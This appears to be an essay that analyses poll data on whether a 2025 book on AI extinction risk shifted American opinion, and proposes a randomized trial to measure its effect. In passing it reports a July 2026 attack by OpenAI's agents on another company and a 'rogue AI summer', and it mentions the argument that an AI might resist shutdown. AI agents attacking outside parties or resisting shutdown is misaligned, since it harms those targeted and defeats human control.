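| April 2023 | | 12% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | |
| April 2024 | | 15% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| June 2025 | 50% | |
| *September 2025: the book comes out* | | |
| December 2025 | | 24% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |
| *July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack another company* | | |
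| After the summer of 2026 | | 34% |

Pew Research Center's surveys show that Americans have grown more concerned about AI since 2021, but nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release and two years before the book. Concern rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within sampling error, and opinion was still much the same as in 2023. The last survey ended on 28 June, nine months after the book came out but before the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer.

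University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found little change. It surveyed 2,519 adults about a month after the book appeared, and their views of AI were mixed, with trends similar to those in 2022.

The Observatory's figures look more favourable to the book, since the share who named AI rose from 15% to 24% between April 2024 and December 2025, but much else happened in those 20 months, including the publication of *AI 2027*. The share then rose another 10 points, to 34%, in less than a year, when the book was no longer new. The Observatory suspects that the cause was faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer". Each survey had only about 300 participants, recruited online, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

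General concern about AI and belief that AI could cause extinction may well change independently. Pew's question would not detect a change in people who were already worried about their jobs and then started worrying about extinction too.

Several polls from September 2026 seem to show a frightened public, but they are hard to compare with earlier ones because the pollsters asked different questions. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

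Answers within a single poll can also be hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a survey from the month after the book's publication, in which 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

### Why the book is hard to credit

Even a clear rise in 2026 would have at least three other explanations.

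AI systems caused serious incidents that were reported in the news, and AI companies and their staff issued warnings. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is far more people than have read any book on the subject. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, though with 1,277 respondents a three-point change could be chance. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise connects the Politico result with warnings from industry figures.

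More people had also tried AI, which could have made them more worried or less. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans were using AI more and that their views of it had become more negative.

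These explanations also overlap with the book's influence. A journalist who had read the book might have covered the July attack more seriously, and a reader might have seen the attack as confirmation of the book's claims. In that case the book and the attack together would have had an effect that neither would have had alone, and there would be no single correct way to divide that effect between them.

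### A study that could separate them

Researchers could avoid much of this by recruiting a large panel of adults and offering a randomly chosen half a free copy of the book. Both halves would live through the same incidents, resignations and product launches, so any lasting difference between them would have to come from the offer.

Many people wouldn't read the book, which makes its effect harder to see:

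effect of the offer = share who read the book because of the offer × effect of reading it

If 30% read it and reading raises the share who are worried by 10 points, the two halves will differ by only 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual level of significance, each half needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the share who are worried. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.03, that is about 4,400 people in each half. If the researchers paid people to finish the book and 80% did, the difference would be 8 points and about 610 people in each half would be enough. The cheaper version has a cost of its own, since people who are paid to finish a book may read it more carefully than people who picked it up at an airport.

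A third group should get a sceptical book, such as *AI Snake Oil*, and a fourth an unrelated popular science book. If people adopt the opinion of whichever author they read last, readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and readers of the sceptical one will shift in opposite directions, and neither side should take much encouragement from its own book's effect.

To measure understanding, the researchers would take the books away and ask people to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, and to give the best objection to that argument. Graders who didn't know which book each person had read would mark the answers. The researchers would ask the same questions six months later to see what people remembered, and whether those who understood the argument were more likely to accept it.

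The researchers could also show a random half of each group a factual account of the July 2026 attack. Comparing the resulting groups would show whether the account worries people more when they have read the book. This matters if a book works mainly by preparing readers for later news, because researchers using an ordinary before-and-after survey would attribute the whole effect to the news.

Such a trial would measure only the effect on readers. To measure the effect of press coverage on everyone else, a publisher could choose 40 similar cities, arrange local radio interviews, library talks and advertisements in 20 of them picked at random, and survey people in all 40. National television would still reach both groups of cities, so the comparison would measure only the effect of local publicity. It is too late to do this for a book that came out in September 2025, but the next book's author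 could plan it before publication.
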